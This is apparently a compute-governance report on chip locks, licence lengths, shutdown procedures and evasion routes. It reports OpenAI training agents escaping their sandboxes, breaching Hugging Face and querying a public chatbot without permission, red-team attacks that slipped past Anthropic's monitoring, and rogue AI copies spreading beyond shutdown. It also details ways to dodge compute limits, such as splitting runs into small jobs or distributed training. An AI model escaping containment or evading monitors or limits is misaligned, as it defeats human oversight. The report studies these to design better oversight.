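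Some much more valuable machines reportedly have a remote shutdown, which nobody has publicly used. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. ASML and its biggest customer, the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, can disable the machines if China invades Taiwan, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). The fuller text republished by TechCentral adds that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability, and that the shutoff is part of the remote servicing the machines need. ASML and TSMC declined to comment, but TSMC's chairman had already hinted in public that an invader would find the factories inoperable.

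ASML also controls the supply of spare parts, which may give it a stronger hold over these machines than remote shutdown does. The machines need such frequent maintenance that they soon stop working without new parts. An invader could perhaps block a shutdown command by cutting the network cable, but would still run out of parts, which only ASML supplies. This works like a dead-man's switch, but has no cryptography for an attacker to break. ASML's control is incomplete, because some customers do part of the routine servicing themselves.

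Manufacturers have no such hold over AI chips, which need far less of their attention and exist in far greater numbers. ASML had shipped just over 200 EUV machines by May 2024, at more than €200 million each. In June 2026, the company denied a claim, for which no evidence is public, that one of them had reached China. It said each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and could hardly be moved or operated without its knowledge (DutchNews.nl (2026)). AI chips are much lighter and easier to move unnoticed. Disabling EUV machines would also cut only the supply of new chips, so a developer that already had enough chips for a forbidden run could still carry it out.

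### Locks that stopped the wrong people

VMware's software lets one physical computer act as many separate "virtual machines", which companies used to run their email, databases and other systems. At midnight on August 12, 2008, by each server's own clock, the latest version began treating its license as expired. Redmond Channel Partner's *VMwares Updates Cause Problems CEO Apologizes* (2008) describes virtual machines that would not switch on or off, were stuck in suspension, or could not move from one server to another.

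VMware had blocked its customers by accident. According to its *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), developers had mistakenly left a time limit meant for test versions in the finished product, and a gap in testing had let it through. Some customers hoped VMware could open a licensing "backdoor" within the hour, but the company replied that there was none. It released a temporary patch by the next day and a full fix on August 14, and later removed such time limits from maintenance releases of its business products (eWeek's *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems*).

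In the meantime VMware suggested setting the server's clock back to before August 12. This worked, though it disturbed anything that depended on the correct time. It would have worked equally well for someone whose license really had expired, so a lock on an AI chip should not rely on a clock that its owner can change. Petrie's firmware design avoids this by counting the chip's own cycles. Its licenses also run out at different moments on different chips, unless the authorizer issues them all together, so a date error could not stop every chip at once.

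A similar fault occurred in June 2026 in TeamViewer DEX, a product that companies use to manage employees' computers. The file that communicates with the licensing service contained a certificate, a signed digital document that authenticates a key until an expiry date. When the certificate expired, a central part of the system would no longer start, and users could not log in or could not carry out instructions. The incident log, TeamViewer's *DEX Platform licensing service. Affected environments are unable to retrieve licensing information* (2026), records that engineers found the cause within about four hours of announcing the problem. By then they had repaired the systems that TeamViewer hosted for single customers. Customers who ran the software on their own computers had to apply a manual fix, and two days later the company was still preparing corrections for some versions.

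Data centers that stay disconnected from outside networks for security would be in the same position as the customers who had to repair their own systems. The expiry date that caused TeamViewer's failure was not meant to control customers. A license scheme for AI chips could contain several expiry dates, for the license, the authorizer's signing key and any certificate for that key, and each could stop lawful work by accident. The key in Petrie's security blocks never expires, because the manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit. However, nobody can replace it on a finished chip if a thief steals the matching private key.

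### Codes on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks built into American nuclear weapons, which cannot be armed until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, because he and his advisers worried that a host country's forces might use the weapons or that Soviet-bloc troops might capture them.

The first locks on American nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Engineers soon saw that an intruder could wire around a lock attached to the outside of the firing circuit, so they buried later versions deep in the weapon. They also gave up trying to make the lock indestructible. In the most advanced types, too many wrong codes or an attempt at bypass disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. Petrie's security blocks and the FlexHEG enclosure rely on the same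 two ideas. Installing the newer locks took a long time even under a presidential order, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

The navy was the last service to adopt the locks, in the mid-1990s. Its submarines can be hard to reach by radio, and a crew that could not receive a code could not fire. For decades it relied instead on procedures that required most of the crew to take part. An operator with an isolated data center might object to locks for much the same reason.

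The people who hold American nuclear weapons usually work for the government that holds the codes, but an authorizer of AI chips may distrust their owner. The closest military parallel is Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine had what was then the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up, so locks that hold for a few years can be enough if diplomats use the time. It is unknown whether Ukrainian engineers could eventually have bypassed the locks. When the United States considered sharing its lock technology with Pakistan, Pakistan worried that the Americans might hide a kill switch in it.

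Insiders caused the best-known failure. A related coded switch guarded the launch of America's Minuteman missiles, and until 1977 its code was eight zeros, according to Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert who brought the matter to Congress. The Air Force has since said that it never used such a code to enable a missile, which leaves open whether the switches were set to it. The usual explanation is that commanders feared the real code would be missing when they needed it. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order as an insult. He also recounts that launch officers worked out how one person could use a spoon and a piece of string to turn both of the keys that were supposed to need two people.

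The organization in charge of that lock had made it useless, so no attacker had to break it. An authorizer for AI chips could quietly do the same by issuing licenses that last for years or approving every request, if its staff thought outages were the greater danger.

### Two kinds of error

A gate can refuse work that it should permit, or permit work that it should refuse. The cases divide unevenly between the two.

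| Lock | Who controlled it | Refused when it should not | Permitted when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Nvidia | No prominent case | Yes, through Nvidia's own driver and then through outsiders' software |
| Intel On Demand | Intel and its hardware partners | Only in the eyes of customers who had bought the circuits | No prominent case |
| Farm machinery from Melitopol | Apparently the dealership | No prominent case | Unknown, with a bypass attempt under way |
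| ASML's lithography machines | ASML, and TSMC for its own machines | Never publicly used | Never publicly used |
| VMware's time limit | VMware, by accident | Yes, for up to three days | Yes, for anyone who set the clock back |
| TeamViewer's license check | TeamViewer, by accident | Yes, for some customers for days | No prominent case |
| Codes on nuclear weapons | The US government | Not publicly known | In effect yes, where the code was eight zeros |

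The two software companies' false refusals happened without an attacker and affected many customers at once. They ended within days because the companies wanted to end them. The false permissions in the table lasted longer. Nvidia could not recall its driver, and the Minuteman code reportedly stayed set to zeros for years.

Wrongly blocking the chips and wrongly permitting their use have different consequences for a compute limit. If a faulty lock stops a data center for three days in five years, its owner still has the chips for 99.8% of the time. The outage is expensive, and could be dangerous if a hospital or power grid depends on the chips, but it is temporary. A false permission only has to last long enough for one forbidden run, and the resulting model still exists after the lock is fixed.

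Reducing one error often increases the other, as the Minuteman code illustrates, but the size of the increase depends on the design. Suppose that week-long licenses expire on different days across a large group of chips, and that the authorizer's service fails for three days. If each chip gets a new license only when the old one runs out, about 43% of the chips will stop. If each chip instead tops up to a full week whenever half a week is left, none will. But when the authorizer refuses to renew, a chip that tops up early keeps working for 5.25 days on average instead of 3.5. For 1,000 chips, this comes to an extra 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 15% of the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. That seems acceptable in exchange for surviving a three-day outage, although a stricter limit might not allow it.

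Topping up early would not have helped VMware's or TeamViewer's customers, because the fault lay in the product's own check. Some VMware customers avoided it because they had not yet installed the update. This is a problem for the CNAS plan, in which a security module would block any chip without up-to-date firmware. Such a rule would have dealt with Nvidia's stray driver, but it would also have made every VMware customer install the faulty update. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by sending each update to a small share of chips first and waiting before sending it to the rest, though it could not wait long if the update fixes a hole that owners are already exploiting.

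### Hobbyists, guarded sites and quiet successes

Nvidia's limiter operated under about the worst conditions possible for a lock. The cards were in the homes of ordinary buyers, who could run any software they liked and earned more money the faster the cards ran. One company's developers wrote an unlocking program that anybody could download. Nvidia had no inspectors and little control over buyers after the sale.

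Large AI training runs happen in far fewer places than cryptocurrency mining. If a few thousand guarded data centers held most of the world's AI chips, inspectors could visit them, compare the installed firmware with the approved version and punish operators who had changed it. A company with a business to lose would then be much less tempted to use an unlocking program like NiceHash's. Smaller sites are the weak point because they are harder to find. A group with 16 or 100 chips in an undeclared building is more like a miner than like a large AI company, and could use an unlocking program that someone else had published.

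Hobbyists who break a lock also announce it, so Nvidia learned of each break from the press and could revise its limiter. A state that defeated the lock on its AI chips would keep quiet, and the authorizer might go on issuing licenses for years without knowing that they no longer had any effect. A guarded site therefore needs checks that do not depend on the lock, such as power readings and records of jobs.

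This list also suffers from selection bias. Broken locks and mass outages make news, unlike a license check that works for ten years. CNAS mentions that Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised, and that many online games use a security chip to stop cheating. These mechanisms operate every day with little publicity, so counting failures among famous cases would make locks look worse than they are. Famous cases make remote shutdowns look better than they are, because the harvesters made news when the lock worked, and thieves who restart stolen machines don't publicize it. Secrecy hides both the failures and the successes of locks on nuclear weapons.

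The seven cases can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. Estimating a failure rate would require data on all locked products, not only the failures that made the news. For example, a study could take every server product with an expiring license over ten years and record how many days each was wrongly unavailable and the date of its first working bypass. Insurers and large cloud companies may already have some of the outage figures. The dates of secret bypasses would be much harder to get.

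## Stopping everything at once: company shutdowns, exercises and studies

Even a lock that works on every chip doesn't determine how quickly anybody could stop a whole cluster, or all clusters at once. Such a shutdown has six steps: somebody detects a problem, somebody with authority decides to act, they give an order, the order reaches the machines, the machines stop, and they stay stopped until there is good reason to restart them. One slow step delays the whole shutdown, and if any step fails completely, the shutdown fails too.

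OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went through this process twice in 2026 and published enough detail for outsiders to time some of the steps.

### An escape in September

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training got out of its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests unreleased models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet when it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

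The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. The company later described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

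Deciding and giving the order therefore took about ten times as long as detecting the problem. A delay like that matters for a compute limit too, because 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example do 9 × 10^23 FLOP in two and a half hours, which is 90% of the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Detecting the problem

OpenAI had been much slower in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring at the time concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The company has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business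 Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The replay was a favorable test for the system, because OpenAI had expanded it after studying the same incident. The September alert is better evidence, since nobody had planned that escape.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a harder test, which Anthropic published in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks on all ten runs and caught only eight on every run. Separately, the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

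Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the inference it watches.

These systems are built to detect misbehavior, so they would not react to a well-behaved run that was too large. Detecting that requires counting operations, and a meter can do this with far less computation than a second AI model would need to review everything the first one does. If the count can be trusted, a compute limit is easier to monitor than an AI system's conduct.

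### Deciding to stop

OpenAI already had a rule for cases like the September one. Since August, its most serious alerts have gone straight to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like MIRI's draft treaty, the rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If it applied to the September alert, the run should have ended about two hours earlier than it did.

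The company has since moved toward taking people out of this step. On September 29 it published guidelines for training by reward, which recommend an alert that can call the person on duty and pause the run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can rewrite, so that investigators can rely on them later.

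Whether automatic stopping is wise depends on how often alerts are false. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs in progress and each sets off one false alarm every 100 days. An automatic system would halt ten healthy runs a day. The company could probably tolerate that, because it can check its own logs and resume the runs within the hour. A government that shut down a company's data center by mistake would do more damage and would probably face a lawsuit, so it would want more certainty before acting and would take longer to get it.

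RAND ran an exercise on the government's side of this decision, in which participants played senior officials at a White House meeting during a crisis involving AI. They had trouble working out who or what was behind the attack. An attack by a foreign government requires a very different response from one by a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own, and only some of these responses involve stopping computers.

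An exercise like this is useful for finding decisions that people are unprepared for. It can't predict what real officials would do, because the organizers choose how much information the players get and the players won't bear the consequences. But attribution would probably be difficult in a real crisis too. In September, OpenAI's staff had complete records of their own system and still went hours without knowing whether they should act.

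Attribution matters less if the authorizer is willing to refuse every license at once, but that would also stop the chips the defenders are using.

### Delivering the order: OpenAI's Control Room

On November 9, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping model work across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the headline figure: a job can produce no more output 35 seconds after the system receives an order to stop it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

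1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software asks Control Room for a unique identity number. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to do.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
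4. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, and the engines refuse all of its later requests.

OpenAI put the gate in the inference engines because all research inference passes through a few standard ones. Researchers write their own job software and change it constantly, so a stop command that relied on that software might fail if the software had a fault. The company also continually searches its systems for engines started without the gate.

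The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the engines briefly store recent permissions, so they don't have to check permission for each of a huge number of requests. Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, the engines refuse everything until it returns. It therefore resembles a license scheme whose licenses last about half a minute, and is perhaps the best example of a dead-man's switch operating on AI work at a large developer.

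There are two gaps if the aim is to enforce a compute limit. First, the 35 seconds are counted from the order, and Diario TI points out that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to get from detection to an order. In September that took two and a half hours. Second, the gate controls output from models, and pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text, doesn't use output from a finished model. As OpenAI describes the system, a pretraining run would not pass through the gate, although pretraining can account for most of the compute in a model.

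Salesforce sells a different kind of stop command for the agents its customers use. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and the product then blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs to act. This can make an agent harmless without stopping the chips, so it would not help enforce a limit on how much they compute.

### Keeping the work stopped

OpenAI's first halt began immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when the company stopped its advanced models from producing output in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined the remaining work item by item. For two weeks it also paused reward training on the models it was preparing for release. Kahn dates this pause to late July, but the company didn't announce it until August 18, when its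 largest planned reward training run was still on hold.

The September escape came about a month after that announcement, through a gap that the new controls had missed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. When work resumed, these models no longer had live internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of its strongest models now constantly try to break out of the research systems, so that engineers can find the gaps first. On October 23, two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had identified several new vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

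These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can keep important work stopped for one or two weeks. They are weaker evidence about a general halt, because OpenAI paused certain kinds of work rather than shutting down its computers. During the first pause, it continued smaller training runs and evaluations. To confirm the pause, an outside authorizer would have had to distinguish the forbidden work from everything else on the same chips. Designs for on-chip metering have not yet solved that problem.

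A company that shuts down its systems must also decide when to restart them. In September, OpenAI set its own condition for restarting, which was to confirm that it had closed the gap and then test the system further. It also judged whether it had met that condition, while every extra day cost it money.

### Why a company's own halt is the easy case

When OpenAI stopped its own work, the people giving the order controlled the machines, software and records, and they wanted the order to succeed. Nobody was hiding chips or blocking messages. A government trying to stop an unwilling company would have none of these advantages, and one trying to stop another state would also lack jurisdiction. The two and a half hours in September are therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate.

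Competition also makes a voluntary halt harder. OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. It is encouraging that two companies held back at about the same time, though each could resume whenever it liked. One argument for an outside gate is that a company could stop without wondering whether its rivals had stopped too.

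An AI system might interfere with a shutdown, and Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 for building real-time off-switches into AI clusters. He said that most safety work is in software and assumes somebody can unplug the machines.

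### How long a license should last

If the owner won't cooperate, the authorizer can only let the license expire. A license valid for T days lets an unwilling owner keep computing for up to T days after a refusal, and lets a lawful owner keep computing for up to T days during an outage at the authorizer.

With seven-day licenses, the 1,000 chips in the earlier example could still do 6 × 10^23 FLOP after a refusal. One-day licenses would cut that to 9 × 10^22. Both figures are below the ceiling of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. With 10,000 chips, the extra work could reach 9 × 10^23 FLOP on one-day licenses, just under the ceiling, and six times the ceiling on seven-day licenses.

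Shorter licenses make an outage more disruptive. In the three-day outage considered earlier, where each chip renews only when its license runs out, 43% of chips on seven-day licenses stop, and the average loss, counting chips that keep running, is about 15 hours of work. On one-day licenses, every chip stops within the first day, and the average loss is two and a half days. In a 12-hour outage, half the chips on one-day licenses stop, compared with 7% on seven-day licenses.

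The July incident gives some idea of how short licenses would need to be in an emergency. Suppose that OpenAI's chips had carried licenses, that the alert had come as early as it did in the replay, and that an authorizer had immediately refused all renewals. With one-day licenses, every chip would have stopped at least six hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. With seven-day licenses, about 18% of the chips would have stopped by then. Refusing renewals would also have stopped all of OpenAI's other work on those chips, whereas Control Room can end a single job.

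Larger groups of chips need shorter licenses, because they can do more work after a refusal before their licenses expire. A group will do less than 10^24 FLOP in that time if the number of chips multiplied by the license length in days is under about 11,600. A site with 1,600 chips could have a license of a week, one with 11,600 chips a day, and one with 100,000 chips less than three hours. If the run had already used half its allowance when the refusal came, these times would halve.

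An authorizer could therefore give long licenses to small sites and short ones to large sites. A hospital with a few dozen chips could then keep running through a weeks-long outage, while a company with 100,000 chips would have to renew more often but can afford backup connections and overnight staff. The scheme assumes that the authorizer knows which chips are working together.

A second body could also issue short emergency licenses when the authorizer's service is down. Large sites could then run on short licenses without stopping whenever that service fails. But companies the authorizer had refused would be likely to apply to the second body, so it would need a reliable way to tell an outage from a refusal, and it would have to be as willing as the authorizer to say no.

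### The load on the authorizer

Shorter licenses also require more signatures. For Petrie's security blocks, the number of signatures needed per second is the number of chips times the blocks per chip, divided by the license length in seconds. The table shows how this rate changes with license length for his million chips with 1,000 blocks each, which needed about 23,000 signatures a second at two licenses a day.

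| License length | Most work that 100,000 chips can do after a refusal | Outage that stops every chip | Signatures per second for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 days | 1,650 |
| 1 day | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 day | 11,600 |
| 12 hours | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 12 hours | 23,000 |
| 2.8 hours | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 100,000 |
| 35 seconds, as in Control Room | 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 35 seconds | 29 million |

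Ordinary servers can easily compute 23,000 signatures a second. Keeping the signing key safe while using it that often is harder. Petrie's remedy of storing copies of the key in several places makes this even harder, because a thief could steal any one of them. If the rules required signatures from three governments, the number of signatures would triple, and an outage at any one of the three could stop the chips.

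The load would cause the most trouble during recovery from a long outage, when every block on every chip needs a license at once. An authorizer built for exactly 23,000 signatures a second would take 12 hours to serve them all, so a one-day failure could keep some chips idle for a day and a half. Bringing every chip back within an hour would take 12 times that capacity, about 280,000 signatures a second, and the extra would sit unused nearly all the time.

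A firmware lock with one license per chip would need a thousandth as many signatures, about 23 a second for the same million chips on 12-hour licenses. But it would lose the protection of many separate locks, as would an intermediate design in which one block collected a license and passed it to the others.

Licenses that last a few hours therefore look feasible for the largest clusters, but licenses that last a few seconds do not, at least for security blocks. An authorizer that needs to stop a cluster within minutes would have to send an ordinary stop command or cut the power, and keep the expiring license for owners who defy both.

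### Data centers that anyone can find, and copies that nobody can

How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends largely on where it is running when the order goes out. In an appendix on emergency shutdowns, Barnett and colleagues judge that a system confined to data centers is technically fairly simple to stop. Large sites have known addresses, staff and power lines, so authorities need an accurate list of them beforehand. Barnett and colleagues think tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors faces no technical hurdles, but gathering the chips into declared data centers would take significant effort.

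A trained model is much easier to move than the machines that made it. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable disk. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it ready for use. MIRI's draft treaty would require only clusters of more than 16 chips to be in declared facilities, so a copy could run legally in an undeclared building.

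This is the strongest case for a lock on the chip. An authorizer that refused all renewals would stop a copy on locked chips anywhere, even at an address it did not know. But the lock must already be on the chip, and ordinary computers would not have one. The last of the six steps fails here because somebody can restart the model elsewhere after the data center stops.

For a system that has spread, Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of emergency measure:

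- Authorities would track down the computers it is running on, for example through their network addresses. Barnett and colleagues warn that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible.
- Cloud providers, banks and online job platforms would check that their customers are real people, to keep the system from acquiring money and more computers.
- Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have safety mechanisms to keep a failure in one part from spreading.
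- As a last resort, authorities might shut down parts of the electrical grid, use weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, or deploy cyberweapons.

They present the last group as a subject for research, and are not sure that anybody could shut down a system spread across personal computers. Their plan for a world that recognizes the danger only after serious harm has occurred therefore begins with an emergency response and then sets up compute monitoring. The monitoring would do little against copies already running on machines it doesn't cover.

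In a November 2025 study, RAND assumed that a rogue AI had already spread widely across the world's computers and examined three of the most drastic responses: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialized AI systems to fight the rogue one. RAND concluded that the existing technical options might not be effective.

Each of the three also conflicts with a license scheme, or with the other two. An electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion at high altitude can produce, damages power lines and electronics over a huge area. It would hit hospitals' computers as well as the rogue system's, and it could destroy the equipment needed to coordinate everything else. A government would have to be extremely sure of the cause before using one, but the players in RAND's exercise were not sure who had attacked them.

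Shutting down the internet would separate the model's copies from one another but leave them running, since a computer that already holds the model needs only electricity to run it. It would also block the usual route by which locked chips renew their licenses. Unless the authorizer already had Petrie's backup routes in place, lawful data centers would start to shut down as their licenses expired, within hours at the largest sites if these had the shortest licenses. The authorizer's side would then lose computing power while copies on unlocked computers kept running.

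Specialized AI would do less collateral damage, but it would need a lot of compute, and probably the internet, to reach the machines it was meant to clear. Refusing all licenses would stop it along with the chips it was supposed to protect. Authorities would have to decide beforehand which clusters should keep their licenses in an emergency, and anyone who wanted to escape a shutdown would try to get on that list.

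## Staying under or outside the gate: splitting jobs, unlocked chips and cheaper training

A developer could get past the limit even if nobody could break the lock on a chip and the authorizer always refused when it should. The developer could split a run into pieces that each look permissible, use chips without a lock, or train an equally capable model with less compute. The evidence on these routes comes from modeling what a determined developer could do and from measuring how fast chips and training methods are improving.

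### One run as 58 small ones

In a game-theoretic analysis that Ansari cites, RAND found that a developer could in theory hide the training of BLOOM, a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. The developer would save the partly trained model at the end of each job and load it at the start of the next. On 1,000 rented chips at the speed assumed earlier, each job would take less than three hours and all 58 about a week. MIRI's draft treaty requires approval only from 10^22 FLOP upward, so slightly smaller jobs would not need it.

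Splitting a training run into smaller jobs to stay under the limit is like what banks call structuring, where a customer splits a large cash deposit to stay below the amount that the bank must report. The running count of chip-hours described earlier would catch a split run only if the customer used one account.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers who shared their records would notice nearly all split runs. They build on Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, who proposed cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators. The method has four steps:

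1. Each provider checks every job's total operations, its speed, and the speed of the links between its servers. A job that exceeds a set figure on any of these counts as possible training.
2. The providers report these jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer codes instead of names.
3. Whoever holds the records adds up each customer's consecutive jobs. Jobs that ran at the same time also go into the total if they exchanged a lot of data.
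4. Inspectors investigate if the total passes the limit, or if the customer is computing fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

Disguising a training job helps little against the first step, because a developer can add fake work but cannot remove the operations that training needs. Seferis and Fist found one case that would escape, where the parts of a model train almost independently and the developer joins them at the end. Researchers have done this only at a scale far below the frontier.

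The method suits high limits better than low ones. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs at a hundredth of that, or 10^24 FLOP, which costs roughly $700,000 on chips rented at $2.50 per hour. They accept false alarms because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. A hundredth of MIRI's approval threshold is 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $70. Almost anybody can spend that, so false alarms would be more common.

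Inspectors would also need a way to clear flagged jobs. A company that runs a popular chatbot lawfully exceeds all the figures every day, and could do some training among its other work. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the defense against splitting fails if customers can disguise training well enough that their provider doesn't recognize it. Such a disguise is harder because training uses extra energy, which a provider can measure. Training includes a backward pass, which works out how to correct the model's numbers and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass that produces an answer.

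Sharing records is more practical because a few companies own most of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only a tiny fraction of the other 29%, so the arrangement could fail if a few providers stayed out of it.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

A developer can also spread one run over many small sites, each too small to require registration. Until recently this was impractical, because chips that train a model together normally exchange corrections as large as the model itself after every step. For a model of 100 billion numbers at two bytes each, each set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than four hours to send over a 100-megabit internet connection.

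With low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before contacting the others, then sends only a heavily compressed summary of how its copy has changed. The sites average these changes and continue training. At a compression of about 150 times, each exchange in the example would take less than two minutes. A recent run came close to that compression with negligible loss of quality.

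But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Rahman (2026) estimates this waste with a model in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI paper. He assumes that each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection, and that the developer will wait up to two years.

| Training compute | Threshold it would reach | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute that would produce an equally good model in one data center |
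|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | About 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law | About 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10^25 |

The lowest limit is the cheapest to evade. MIRI's draft already accepted that a single unregistered group of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, and splitting the work across several groups mainly shortens that time. Rahman estimates that seven such sites would run at about 60% efficiency, so at the speed assumed earlier they would need less than six months. At 10^26 FLOP, a developer would spend billions on a model that a single well-planned data center could match with a fifth of the compute.

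Rahman's lowest figure is the most reliable. He fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, so the estimates for thousands of sites are long extrapolations. He adds that some of his assumptions favor the developer, such as an ample supply of good training data.

Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, provides a check on the model. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train 72.7 billion parameters over the internet, and spent 94.5% of its time computing instead of waiting for data. The biggest comparable models in a 2025 survey that Ansari cites had about 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, nearly 140 times as much, and the gap to the newest models is probably wider, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that frontier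 training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. However, Covenant-72B already used almost half as much compute as MIRI's ceiling.

These methods weaken limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth as well as limits on cluster size. The cap of 1 gigabyte a second in the "fixed set" proposal described earlier is 80 times the speed of the 100-megabit internet connections in Rahman's estimates. Scher and Thiergart suggest a much tighter cap, under which a group of perhaps 128 chips could send out enough data for text answers but not for training updates. Rahman's figures support the idea. When he cuts the connection from 100 megabits a second to 10, the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run rises from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But this works only in a declared data center where inspectors control the cables, because the owner of a hidden site can buy faster broadband.

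Rahman seems to disagree with Seferis and Fist about whether anyone would notice the traffic. Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a recognizable pattern, because a training job in a cloud normally exchanges no data with the outside world. Rahman thinks that monitoring internet traffic is nearly useless, because most of it is encrypted and the volumes are no larger than a household's. Both can be right, since a cloud provider can measure what enters and leaves each rented machine, but nobody does this for machines that a developer owns.

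MIRI's draft treaty would make a training run split across small sites illegal, because its definition of a cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that such runs would still be feasible. Inspectors who found one small site might also be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

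### Chips that never had a lock

Most chips already in use could not be fitted with a strong lock, so they would stay outside a chip-level gate. But their share of the world's AI computing power could shrink quickly. If that total doubles every ten months and every new chip has a lock, unlocked chips would make up about 4% of it after four years.

Growth has recently been slightly faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, as of November 2026 capacity was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, doubling about every nine months. At that rate the unlocked share would be about 2% after four years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so growth may be slowing.

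But the share of chips that are unlocked is a poor guide to whether a fixed limit will hold, because unlocked chips keep their computing power when more locked ones are built. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and it is certainly higher now, since Broadcom alone shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. If authorities gathered 99.9% of those 15 million into monitored buildings, the 15,000 they missed could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in under 19 hours.

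The old chips would wear out slowly. Rahman cites Meta's experience in training Llama 3.1, where hardware failed about once every 50,000 chip-hours. Even if each failure had permanently destroyed a chip, about half the chips running nonstop would still work after four years.

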